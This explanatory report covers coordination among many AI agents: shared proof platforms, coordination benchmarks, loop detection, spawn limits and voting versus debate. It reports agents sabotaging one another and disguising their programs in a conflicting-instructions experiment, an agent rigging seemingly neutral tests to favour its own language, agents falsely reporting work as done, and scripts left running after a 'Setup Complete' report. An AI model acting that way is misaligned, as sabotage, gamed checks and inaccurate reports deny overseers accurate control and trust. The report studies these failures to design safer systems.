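*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where agents can work on different parts of a proof at the same time. Nobody can edit a statement once an agent has submitted it, so other agents can use it in their proofs before anyone has proved it. The paper's example is the Sensitivity Conjecture, a theorem about networks. Its proof rests mainly on three lemmas. One agent proves the theorem assuming the lemmas are true, while others prove the lemmas, and the platform marks the theorem as proved when the last lemma is done. If the lemmas and the final argument take a day each, the whole job can take about a day, plus the time to write the statements.

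A Lean statement is an unusually good interface because it specifies exactly what an agent must prove. Any valid proof will do, whatever its style, so two agents can't produce clashing halves the way they did in Yan's example of the bird and the background. Lean also checks each proof automatically, so agents can build on each other's work without trusting each other.

But Lean can't check whether a statement is the one its author intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements were faithful to the original mathematics. A false statement can also waste work, because agents may spend hours trying to prove it or build other proofs on it. In the Fermat run, agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone worked on it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a companion document, describes a lemma that one reviewing agent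 approved on the last day. A second reviewer computed a case that the first had only argued about and found a counterexample before anyone had written a proof that used the lemma.

The combined result can be wrong even when each part passes its own check. Prove2Me checks each proof against only the statements it relies on, so it could accept two theorems whose proofs each assume the other. After the final theorem was proved, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, built them as a single project, and ran two independent checking programs on the result. Other projects also need a final check of the whole, such as running the complete software after each component has passed its own tests.

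The separation also produced a lot of duplication. Roughly 40% of the theorem statements in the proof files are exact copies of statements in other files, and agents redeclared one basic lemma in over 300 files. Upgrading Lean and its library changed 26% of the proof files, and 19% needed individual repair. These figures come from Claude's assessment of the proof, which Anthropic published. The duplication matters little for a proof that only has to be correct, but it would matter a great deal in software that people maintain for years. In such software, someone should regularly move common code into a shared library that has its own owner.

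### A thousand agents with general tools

In November 2026, a second team produced the proof again without Prove2Me. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes the run, which used an early version of that model.

| | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | One lead and 999 helpers |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
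| Length of proof | 13 million lines | About 1.9 million lines |
| Shared records | Prove2Me's graph of statements | A database and a code repository |
| Human direction | Occasional priorities | None |
| Material supplied | The final statement, plus existing Lean libraries | 60 statements, the definitions they use, a one-sentence sketch of the route, 47 lemmas proved by the first team, and Lean's main library |

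The second team finished about nine times as fast, but the times aren't directly comparable because it had a newer model and started with 59 intermediate milestones as well as the final theorem. The first team had to find its own milestones and state them precisely, which is much of the difficulty of dividing a task. The November run therefore shows that a very large team can complete a project when the main interfaces already exist. It is weaker evidence that such a team could work out the interfaces itself.

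It does show that an ordinary SQL database can serve as the shared record. The agents used one to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work. The researchers chose it partly because it can handle simultaneous writes from 1,000 agents, and partly because Claude can already use one. For the proofs, each agent had its own branch (a private copy of the code) in a shared Git repository, and asked to merge its work into the main copy, where a grader checked it.

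When agents shared a single machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents ran out of memory, disk space or processing power, and the researchers had to stop or restart them. Giving each agent its own small virtual machine solved this, but agents could then see each other's work only through the repository and the database.

The number of agents is a poor guide to how much a team will produce. Chen and colleagues report that six agents on two consumer subscriptions formalised a textbook in 13 days, in 151,000 lines. An earlier project formalised another textbook in a week, in 130,000 lines, using 30,000 agent runs at an estimated cost of $100,000. The six agents had stronger models and a different book, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the platform. But Chen and colleagues also find that when large teams share one tightly connected body of code, every change has to wait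 in a single queue to be merged, and adding agents would make this bottleneck worse.

### A game without interfaces

Anthropic's game-building teams also had shared records, but no fixed interfaces. Each team had 10 to 80 agents and 12 hours to build a web-based text fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the team shared a forum and a code repository. Larger teams merged a smaller share of their proposed changes, and the drop was steep with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Teams of 80 agents running these models proposed 876 and 980 changes, but the changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

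Anthropic also measured how much the agents worked on the same files. If $w_f$ is the fraction of file $f$ that an agent wrote itself, the agent's code-sharing score is

$$\frac{\sum_f w_f\,(1 - w_f)}{\sum_f w_f}.$$

An agent that wrote all of one file and a tenth of another scores $0.09/1.1$, or about 0.08, while one that contributes small pieces to many files scores close to 1. The median agent scored low with Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, whose agents had avoided conflicts by working in separate files. Anthropic counts this as hardly working together.

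Giving each file one owner keeps agents working in separate files, which prevents merge conflicts. Separate files helped the first Fermat team, whose agents had exact statements connecting their files and a program that could reject a bad part. A game has no equivalent definition of a good combat system, or of how it should fit the map and the story. Separate files prevented merge conflicts in the game too, but they also left the agents with little reason to settle how the parts should fit. The resulting games didn't run at human speed, and their interfaces were very hard to understand.

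If several agents are going to build a game like this, one agent or a person should first write the central rules, such as what a character consists of and what happens when two characters fight. It would also help to build a tiny playable version before starting the other agents, so that they can test each new part by running it with that version.

### Two agents in the same code

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the parts of the work overlap. It has 652 tasks based on 12 open-source software libraries. In each task, two agents add different features to the same code. Each agent sees only its own feature and works on its own copy, but the two can exchange messages at any time. A program then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The features are compatible, but in 77.3% of tasks the reference solutions edit conflicting parts of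 the code.

Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that implemented both features. In a smaller test of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Success should fall somewhat if each extra agent brings another feature that can fail. If every agent had the same independent chance of success, the two-agent result would imply about 57% for three and 47% for four. The actual decline was steeper, which is consistent with added agents also conflicting with the others.

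Messages took up as much as 20% of the agents' steps. They significantly reduced merge conflicts for most models but didn't significantly improve success. Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing agreement on where to edit from agreement on what to build. In one case, two agents agreed on which lines of a file each would edit, but they still failed because they never discussed the parameter values their code would use. File ownership settles only where each agent edits, so an interface has to cover what they build.

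Broken promises were another common cause of failure. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it was done, but the merged code contained no such check. Its partner couldn't verify the report because it couldn't see the first agent's copy of the code. The researchers read 50 failed runs by hand and attributed 32% of the failures to broken promises, 26% to poor communication, and 42% to wrong expectations about the partner. In that last group, one agent had clearly described its work, but the other carried on as if the work didn't exist.

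The successful pairs were more specific, and runs without merge conflicts contained more line numbers and file names. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4% of runs had conflicts, compared with 51.5% otherwise. This difference held in seven of eight difficulty groups, but Khatua and colleagues didn't assign agents to plan early, so some of it may come from other features of those runs. They suggest that agents paste the actual definition of a function into a message instead of describing it, and run a joint check before declaring the work finished.

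CooperBench tests models from 2025 on tasks deliberately divided in an awkward place. Its results are best read as a measure of how much a bad division hurts performance, and newer models may be affected less. When two features change the same function, the simplest remedy is still to give both to one agent.

### Putting separate facts together

Even when the work divides cleanly, the agents still have to combine their results. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) split the data for 30 computing problems equally among 2 to 100 agents, who had to communicate to find the answer. Its 1,620 experiments compared three open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and three ways of communicating: messages to one agent, messages to everyone, and shared files. With the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, an average of 36.9% of the agents submitted the correct answer to the whole problem.

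| Type of problem | 2 agents | 10 agents | 50 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One total from everyone's data, such as a maximum | 85.0% | 68.7% | 38.1% | 40.6% |
| Each part depends on its neighbours, such as a running total | 61.7% | 28.3% | 17.4% | 14.3% |
| Any part may depend on any other, such as sorting | 36.2% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The amount of data grew with the number of agents, so the larger problems were harder for teams and single agents alike. To account for this, Liu and colleagues also tested a single agent with all the data. On sorting problems, a single agent running GPT-OSS-120B was right 80.0% of the time with two agents' worth of data and 26.7% with fifty agents' worth. Teams of two and fifty agents running the same model were right 41.0% and 0.0% of the time, respectively.

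The agents were good at working out whom to talk to. Without instructions, they sent their data to one collector when the problem needed a single total, and mostly to their neighbours when it needed a chain. They were much worse at using the data they received. Liu and colleagues classified about 300 runs and found that agents submitted too early in 37.2% of them, ended with different answers in 29.9%, and calculated wrongly from complete data in 28.6% (some runs had more than one fault). In one run, an agent gave its final answer after hearing from only 28 of 100 agents.

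Shared files did not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues conclude that they generally did worse than messages to everyone, but their figures show this only for DeepSeek (31.5% against 40.4%). For the other two models, shared files did slightly better. The medium seems to matter less than whether an agent knows when it has everything it needs, which a list of finished work can show directly. The agent combining the sleeping-pill results should start only when all 240 rows have the status "checked".

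Requiring every agent to have the full answer also makes the test harder than most real jobs, where only one agent needs it. An ordinary program can find a maximum or sort a list without mistakes. If the sleeping-pill team has to find papers that report the same trial, its twelve readers should record each trial's registration number and let a program look for repeats, rather than compare notes. An agent then has to judge only the doubtful cases.

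### When a role is more than a label

In the game experiment, Anthropic tried three sets of instructions. The first told agents to form teams and cooperate. The second prescribed teams for jobs such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. The third made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. The choice of instructions made little difference. A job title adds little when every agent has the same model, repository and permissions.

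One of Prove2Me's roles depends on withholding information, as does the code reviewer at Cognition that starts with an empty context. Before people approve an important statement, an auditing agent translates the Lean version back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the original text. A person then compares the translation with the original. If the auditor had seen the original, it might write down what the statement was supposed to mean and miss what the Lean version actually means.

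*LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines roles by limiting each agent's job. The system keeps the whole plan of a proof in one Lean file, which is also the shared record. Four agents construct, audit, prove and repair it, each under a contract that sets its scope. The contracts are meant to stop local repairs from damaging distant parts of the proof, a problem Zhang and colleagues saw in long projects. Because the agents share one file, these limits have to prevent the damage that other systems prevent by giving parts of the work separate owners.

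A designer can test a role by deleting its title from the instructions. If the agent would still have different information, tools, permissions or standards for accepting work from the other agents, the role probably affects the work. Otherwise, a title such as "you are an expert tester" was probably just a label.

The same test applies to leaders. A lead agent is useful if only it can assign tasks or change an interface, because two agents then can't make conflicting changes. It becomes a bottleneck if all the data has to pass through it. In Silo-Bench, agents that became leaders without being told to made results worse on the hardest problems, because they had too much data to process. The 999 helpers and their lead shared most of their information through a database, which the helpers could use without going through the lead.

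### Working without a central plan

Some problems need hardly any division of work. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, an open platform where agents work on unsolved mathematical problems without anyone assigning the work. Each problem has a program that verifies solutions, a public leaderboard and a forum for questions and partial results. By May 2026, agents on the platform had found 11 solutions better than any previous one by a person or an AI system.

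The verifier and leaderboard largely replace a plan. An agent can see the best result so far and try to improve it, and a failed attempt uses tokens but doesn't damage other agents' work. Duplicate attempts are also less wasteful here than in a software project, since two agents working on the same problem may try different methods. The number of records doesn't show how much of the benefit came from sharing ideas and how much came from making many attempts.

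*Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2025) comes closer to separating them. In its experiment, a network of differing agents that could communicate and a comparable set of agents working independently both analyzed genetic data from three groups of cancer patients. Experts rated the network's findings higher for novelty and quality. But the findings are hypotheses that nobody has yet confirmed in a laboratory, and the ratings are partly a matter of taste. A team can generate ideas this way without a verifier like EinsteinArena's, but people still have to decide which ones to believe.

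## Stopping loops and runaway activity

A list of finished work can show that agents are no longer making progress, but a person or a program still has to notice and stop them. Loops come in four kinds, and a test for one kind usually misses the others.

| Kind of loop | What appears in the log | A test that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| One agent repeats a step | The same tool call with the same result, several times | Compare each call and its result with earlier ones |
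| Two agents answer each other without end | Messages alternate, worded differently each time, while no file or task status changes | Count the messages since the last finished piece of work |
| Agents undo each other's work | A shared file or program keeps returning to an earlier version, and the changes come from different agents | Compare each new version with all earlier ones |
| Agents keep creating agents | New agents start faster than old ones finish, often with nearly the same instructions as their parents | Count all the agents that descend from one request |

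### One agent repeating a step

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines this loop exactly, and MAST also lists it as a failure type. If $x_t$ is the tool call at step $t$ together with its result, the step is a loop when $x_t = x_i$ for some earlier step $i$. In one of the paper's runs, an agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server and received the coordinates of one. Instead of marking that server as visited, it repeated the search twice and got the same coordinates, because the server was still unmarked.

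An agent that checks every minute whether a download has finished fits the definition because it keeps getting the same answer, but it isn't stuck. A designer can avoid these false alarms by giving agents a tool that returns only when the download is done. This also stops many agents from flooding a shared service with checks.

Runs with loops fail more often. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 48% of looping runs failed, compared with 12% of the others, though hard tasks probably cause some of the loops and some of the failures. Shortening an agent's history makes loops more common. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history and in 57.3% when the software summarised everything beyond 4,096 tokens. To find out why, the researchers made two versions of each of 300 shortened histories, one with the agent's latest tool call and one without. The agent repeated that call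 in 3.3% of samples when the history included it and in 48.8% when it didn't.

Including a list of past actions in summaries hardly helped, and 52.0% to 62.7% of runs still looped. A record prevents most immediate repeats, but a long run has many chances for a repeat, and agents sometimes ignore a record that is still in their context. Chen, Singh and colleagues got better results by training models to prefer the action that had eventually ended a loop over the one that had continued it. After this training, only 6.1% of Qwen3-8B's runs looped, although its success rate barely changed. The larger Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

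### Two agents answering each other

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's office, run by an agent called Claudius. The researchers added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as the shop's chief executive, and gave the two a channel to discuss business strategy. Staff sometimes found in the morning that the agents had chatted all night and drifted into talking about "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, Cash declared an "ultimate final achievement" after 12 hours and 47 minutes, and Claudius replied with an "ultimate final confirmation". Each message announced the end of the conversation but gave the other agent something to reply to.

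Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, an interview with Anthropic researchers, suggests an explanation: two models talking freely reach a natural stopping point, thank each other, and carry on. Training has given each a slight tendency towards warmth, which compounds over about 50 turns. Appointing a manager didn't prevent this in the shop, perhaps because Cash and Claudius ran on the same model. Anthropic eventually curbed the chatter with firmer prompting. A turn limit would also help, as would a rule that agents reply only to questions and new results.

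The longest exchange between agents in the literature was much shorter than first reported. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email, chat accounts and their own computers, and invited twenty researchers to try to break them. One researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's posts with their thoughts and a follow-up question. According to the paper's first version, the exchange lasted nine days or more and used about 60,000 tokens. According to the corrected version, it lasted about one hour and ended when the agents shut down the scheduled jobs sustaining it. By then they had designed a coordination protocol that nobody had asked for.

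An earlier incident on the same server had also looked like an endless loop, and the agents' owner panicked and took Flux down. A person turned out to have been prompting the agents every few messages. Before stopping a conversation, it is worth checking who sent the messages that restarted it.

### Agents undoing each other's work

Agents are especially likely to undo each other's work when people give them incompatible instructions. Anthropic tested this with three copies of the same model, each on its own virtual machine. A fourth machine held a Python program, and each agent had to rewrite it in a different language: Rust, TypeScript or Go. At the start, none of the agents knew the others existed. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model they tested.

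With every model, the agents soon took the others' changes for deliberate interference and began to sabotage them. They locked each other out, stopped each other's programs and disguised their own, with increasing aggression. Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

- *force*, in which one agent removed the others' access;
- *passivity*, in which all but one agent gave up;
- *truce*, in which all three agreed on a way to end the conflict;
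- *no settlement* within the four hours.

With Mythos 5, about 118 of the 120 episodes (98%) ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or never settled. In many of the truces, the agents recognised that they had conflicting instructions, removed their harmful code, left written apologies and asked for a human to step in.

The 98% is less reassuring than it sounds, because things can go wrong before a truce. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force and only later gave the others their access back. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which language ran fastest. The Rust agent looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losers gave up their assignments. The contest ended the loop, but it left two of the three instructions unfulfilled without any person having chosen which two.

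The experiment guaranteed a conflict and gave the agents enough access to interfere with one another, so it can't show how often such conflicts arise, although Anthropic based it on behaviour it had seen in real use. The simplest prevention is to let only one agent or person replace the running program. The other agents can still build their versions, but they have to request the replacement, so the owner receives three incompatible requests instead of finding a damaged machine.

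Agents can undo each other's work without sabotage. In Reid and colleagues' hypothetical retail company, the stock agent raises its orders, the cash agent delays them, and the stock agent then marks them all as critical. Each action is different, so a search for repeated actions would find nothing, but a record of each order's status would show the same orders speeding up and slowing down.

### Agents creating agents

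An agent that can create other agents can also give them its whole task. *LCM* (2026), which describes a system for managing long contexts, warns that an agent could pass its task to a copy with an identical prompt. The copy could then do the same, and the chain could continue without any agent doing the work. The paper's tests produced no case of this.

Suppose each agent creates $m$ others on average. The original agent is expected to have $m$ children, $m^2$ grandchildren and so on, so the expected total is

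$$1 + m + m^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-m} \quad \text{when } m < 1.$$

At $m = 0.5$ the total is 2 agents, at 0.9 it is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. At $m = 1$, every generation adds one more agent on average, and the sum has no finite value. Above 1, each generation is larger than the one before.

Wang (2026), in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, applies this formula to agents with permission to do something irreversible, such as deploying code. Safety then depends on how many of each agent's children inherit the permission. If each such agent creates four others and each of those has a 20% chance of receiving the permission, $m$ is 0.8 and the expected number of agents with permission is 5. There can be far more agents without it, provided they work where they can do no harm.

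Wang also warns that an actual tree may be much larger than its expected size. For example, suppose each agent has a 30% chance of creating three others and otherwise creates none. Here $m$ is 0.9 and the average total is 10 agents, but 70% of runs consist of a single agent, and the other 30% average 31. A designer who tried three runs would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing a single agent every time, and might conclude that no limit was needed.

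A hard cap is therefore safer than a low average. If the original agent and its descendants may each create up to three agents, down to a depth of 3, the total can't exceed $1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40$. The limit on children matters as much as the limit on depth, because with ten children each, the same depth allows 1,111 agents. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a system with a default depth of 3. *AgentSpawn* (2026) also proposes three levels but counts the original agent as one of them, which would reduce the cap from 40 to 13. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), OpenAI's Codex disables the tools for creating agents for any agent at the maximum depth. This is more dependable than an instruction, which an agent can overlook.

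A depth limit may block a useful division of the work, so the system in *LCM* has none. Instead, each agent that delegates must hand over less than its whole task. The chain of delegation must then end, but it can still be long. If an agent with 240 papers kept one and passed on 239, and each later agent did the same, the chain would reach 240 agents. The rule also doesn't apply when an agent splits its task among several child agents at once, so the total number of agents still needs a cap.

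### What a limit has to cover

Agent frameworks let developers limit the number of steps or turns, but developers leave the limits out or put them in the wrong place. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 loops without an effective limit, in 47 of the projects. Of these loops, 17 retried indefinitely after an error, 16 could call tools indefinitely, and 14 were conversations between agents with no limit on turns. These are faults in code, and most may never have caused an incident. The true number is higher, because the search missed at least seven loops and couldn't detect agents that keep talking without making progress.

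A limit stops a loop only if it covers the path that repeats. Suppose a reading agent may take ten steps per request, and a checker can send a number back to it without limit. Each return starts a new request, so the loop can continue indefinitely even though no request exceeds ten steps. The designer also has to limit how many times the checker can send a number back.

Programs that agents start need limits too. When a researcher asked the agent Ash to keep a timestamp in a file current and check whether it had gone stale, Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported "Setup Complete". The task ends there in a log of Ash's messages, but the scripts kept running. Ending a task should therefore also end every process and scheduled job that belongs to it.

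An agent's budget has to cover its child agents as well. Under Wang's rule for risk budgets, which works equally well for tokens, what an agent uses plus what it gives its children may not exceed what it received. An agent with a million tokens could keep 400,000 and give three children 200,000 each. If each of 40 agents instead received its own million, the team could use 40 million. A budget that refills itself also lets the total exceed the original amount. Fortune (2026) reported on a chief executive whose token account charged his card another $1,000 whenever it ran out, so an empty account never stopped the work.

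### Why a step limit alone is not enough

A step limit ends a loop without fixing its cause. If an agent reading twenty papers gets stuck on the fourth and runs out of steps, seventeen papers remain unfinished. Restarting it with the same context will probably lead it back to the fourth paper. Raising the limit lets the loop run longer. Lowering it cuts off tasks that need many steps, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also points out.

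Blocking the repeated action isn't enough either. In the DeLoop experiments, Chen and colleagues added a program that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result. Qwen3-8B succeeded on 25.3% of tasks with the blocker and 25.1% without it. With the blocker, the model still proposed calls it had already made in about 70% of tasks, so the blocker had not helped it choose a better next step.

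When an agent reaches a limit, the system has to do something different. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests telling the agent that it is repeating itself, returning to a checkpoint from before the loop, or going to the user with partial results. When the parts of a task are independent, skipping the one that is stuck is often better. The reader agent could mark its fourth paper "unresolved" and continue with the fifth, and an agent with an empty context could retry the fourth once at the end.

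### Stopping rules and their costs

A team needs several stopping rules because each covers cases that the others miss. The thresholds below are starting points for the sleeping-pill team and should be adjusted after a trial run.

| Rule | For the 240 papers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A measure of progress must improve | Pause a reader that has finished no row in 30 minutes | False alarms on long papers; some tasks have no good measure |
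| The budget is fixed | Set one token total for the whole team, with no automatic refill | Cuts off work that is slow but useful |
| Software detects repeated states | Flag a third identical call with an identical result, or a row that returns to an earlier value | Flags legitimate waiting; misses reworded messages |
| A named party may end the task | A program closes the job when every row is "checked" or "unresolved" | A fault in that program can end the job too early or not at all |
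| Conflicting instructions go to a person | Stop and ask if one instruction says to include double doses and another says to leave them out | The person's time, and work that has to wait |

Progress should be measured from the shared record, not from what agents report. Claudius and Cash reported achievements all night. A row that a checker has accepted, with the page number where the reader found the figure, is much harder to produce just by exchanging messages.

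Detecting loops can use few tokens if simple rules run first. *CANDID* (2026) describes a system for agents that operate a computer by clicking and scrolling. Its rules flag repeated clicks in the same area and repeating cycles of two to four actions, which a search for one repeated action would miss. The system calls a model only after a rule flags a possible loop. The model checks whether the next action would continue the loop without progress, and the system intervenes only if it would.

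Whoever has the authority to end a task also needs the means to end it. In another of the *Agents of Chaos* tests, a researcher pressed Ash to leave a chat server. Ash said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but answered again whenever someone new addressed it. Shapira and colleagues point out that it had no way to filter incoming messages or halt its own processing. An orchestrator that can declare a job finished but can't stop its workers' messages and programs would have the same problem.

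Escalation works best early, before agents start defending their changes. An agent that finds its change reversed could leave the shared file as it is, report both instructions to a person and turn to other work. Only conflicts between instructions need to go to a person. If two agents disagree about whether a table lists 12 minutes or 21, one of them can check the paper.

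## Combining agents' answers without creating an echo chamber

Agents can settle a dispute by opening the paper if it contains the answer. But whether a trial was careful enough to include is a matter of judgement, and several agents may judge it differently, so the designer needs a rule for combining their answers. The agents can vote without seeing each other's answers, or they can discuss their answers and possibly change their minds. Voting takes less compute and is usually at least as accurate when all the agents have the same evidence. Discussion is worth the extra compute mainly when the agents have different information.

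### Why voting works

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved what people now call the jury theorem. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each voter is right with the same probability $p$, and the voters' errors are independent. A majority of $n$ voters, with $n$ odd, is then right with probability

$$\sum_{k>n/2}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If $p$ is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises with $n$ and approaches 1. With three voters who are each right 70% of the time, all three are right in 34.3% of cases and exactly two in 44.1%, so the majority is right in 78.4%. If $p$ is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

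| Accuracy of each voter | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 55% | 57% | 63% |
| 70% | 78% | 92% |

With more than two possible answers, voting can work even if each agent is usually wrong. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove in *Debate or Vote* that a large enough vote will almost always find the right answer if each agent is more likely to give that answer than any single wrong one.

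Independence is the hard condition to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that secret voting stops voters from influencing each other, but their errors can still have a common cause, such as shared evidence or methods. Suppose 20% of the trials have misleading abstracts, and agents judge those correctly only 30% of the time and the rest 80% of the time. Average accuracy is still 70%, but a majority of eleven agents is now right in only 81% of cases. A thousand agents would do no better than 80%, because the majority would be wrong on nearly every trial with a misleading abstract. Copies of one model also tend to make the same errors, which has a similar effect.

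### How agents that answer in turn lock into an error

Suppose the agents post their verdicts on a shared forum one after another, and each reads the earlier posts before adding its own. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, modelled this situation for people. Everyone in the model has a private signal, which here is the agent's own reading of the trial, and everyone can see what others chose but not why. Take signals that are right 70% of the time:

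1. Agent 1 posts what its own reading suggests.
2. Agent 2 does the same. If its reading contradicts agent 1's post, the two cancel out, and it goes with its own.
3. If the first two posts agree, agent 3 repeats them whatever its own reading suggests, because two readings outweigh one.
4. Agent 4 knows that agent 3 would have posted the same thing in any case, so it too has two readings against its own, and it repeats them. So does every later agent.

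If the first two posts disagree, they cancel out, and agent 3 is in the same position as agent 1. The first two agents are both wrong in 9% of cases, both right in 49%, and split in 42%. Since a split only restarts the process, the group locks into the wrong answer with probability

$$\frac{0.3^2}{0.3^2+0.7^2} = \frac{0.09}{0.58} \approx 15.5\%.$$

The percentage stays the same however many agents follow. A thousand agents answering in turn are right 84.5% of the time, hardly better than five who vote independently (83.7%). The result also depends on what an undecided agent does. Bikhchandani and colleagues originally had it toss a coin, which makes some posts uninformative from the start. With that rule, the group is wrong 24.7% of the time, more often than three independent voters.

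Each agent in this model makes the best use of what it can see and is willing to disagree, so more rational agents wouldn't fix the problem. The group goes wrong because the later agents' readings never reach the forum. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the research that followed, describes the remedy, which is to make the signals visible as well as the choices. The group's shared evidence then keeps growing, and the group eventually settles on the right answer. AI agents can do this by posting the passage that led to a verdict along with the verdict.

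The order in which agents answer also matters. If the first agent is right 71% of the time and the rest 70%, the second agent should defer to the first even when its own answer would differ. Every later agent then does the same, and the group is only as accurate as its first member. An orchestrator that gives its opinion first, or a strong model that answers before weaker ones, could have this effect. According to the survey, judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority, which avoids the problem.

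Cascades are also easy to break because they rest on little evidence. One new piece of evidence against the group's answer, such as a quotation from the trial's methods section, can give the next agent reason to consult its own reading again.

### Herding among language models

Real agents also follow each other, though they don't calculate probabilities this neatly. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models using 168,480 agents and 48 newly generated songs. Each agent saw all the titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, one group of 1,440 agents worked without seeing anyone else's choices. Eight groups of 720 saw how many recommendations each song had received so far, and another eight groups of the same size saw those counts with the songs sorted by them.

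The researchers measured how far a group drifted from independent judgement using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$. Here $p_i$ is song $i$'s share of the group's recommendations and $q_i$ is its share among the independent agents. Groups of every model drifted significantly, even when agents saw only the counts. Parallel groups also ended up with different favourites. When the list was sorted by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to independent agents did, for all 13 models.

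The experiment copies Music Lab, an earlier one with people. In 15 of Music Lab's 16 groups, later choices moved back towards independent taste, but the models' groups showed no such consistent recovery. On average the models also drifted further than people, although the comparison is rough because the people listened to the songs and downloaded them, while the models read lyrics. Models that don't reason before answering drifted 2.4 times as far as those that do when they saw only counts, and 3.2 times as far when they saw sorted lists. GPT-5 came close to the human level.

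Songs have no correct answer, so these figures show how much agents follow each other, not how often following makes them wrong. They are still a good reason to hide running totals and "likes" from agents that haven't answered yet.

### Debate, step by step

Multi-agent debate avoids the problem of answering in turn, because all the agents answer at once. In the common version, which follows a 2023 protocol by Yilun Du and colleagues, it has four steps:

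1. Each agent answers the question alone.
2. Each agent receives the question again, along with every agent's last answer, and writes a new answer.
3. The agents repeat this for a fixed number of rounds, often two or three.
4. A program takes a majority vote on the final answers.

A simple vote among five agents takes five model calls. Adding two rounds in which each agent sees the earlier answers raises the total to 15, and the added calls are longer because they include those answers.

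Early results on multi-agent discussion conflicted. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the work of Du and colleagues among the studies that found a gain, and a 2024 study by Smit and colleagues among those that found no effect.

A debate ends in a vote, so Choi and colleagues also counted the votes before the debate began, to separate the effect of debating from the effect of voting. They used five agents, seven question sets and nine debate designs that varied the number of rounds and whose answers each agent saw.

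| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best of the nine debate designs | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote with no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

The largest loss was in arithmetic. One Qwen agent was right 81.4% of the time and a vote was right 99.0% of the time, but after five rounds in which every agent saw every answer, debate was right only 67.0% of the time. Debate beat voting on some question sets, including medical questions with Qwen, where the best debate design scored 81.6% and voting scored 79.4%. Both models are small, but a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gave much the same result on the two sets the researchers tried, where voting matched the best debate design or did very slightly better. Averaged over the two small models, the results match those in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit, so the audit and *Debate or Vote* shouldn't count as separate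 evidence.

### Why debate alone doesn't raise expected accuracy

Choi and colleagues also explain the result with a model in which each agent's belief works like an urn of marbles, one colour for each possible answer. To answer, the agent draws a colour at random. After reading the others' answers, it adds one marble for each answer it saw. Suppose the urn has $S$ marbles, a share $p$ of them in the colour of the right answer, and the agent reads $m$ answers that are each right with probability $p$. The expected share afterwards is

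$$\frac{pS + pm}{S + m} = p.$$

For example, if seven of an agent's ten marbles stand for the right answer and it reads five answers, it will add 3.5 right marbles on average. That makes 10.5 out of 15, which is still 70%. A particular debate may move towards the truth or away from it, but on average the agents' accuracy doesn't change. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. In the experiments, the agents' mean accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round.

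Discussion can make a group's majority vote less accurate, even if each agent's accuracy stays the same, by reducing the independence that makes voting useful. If five agents answer independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. If they talk until they always agree, and each is still right 70% of the time, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

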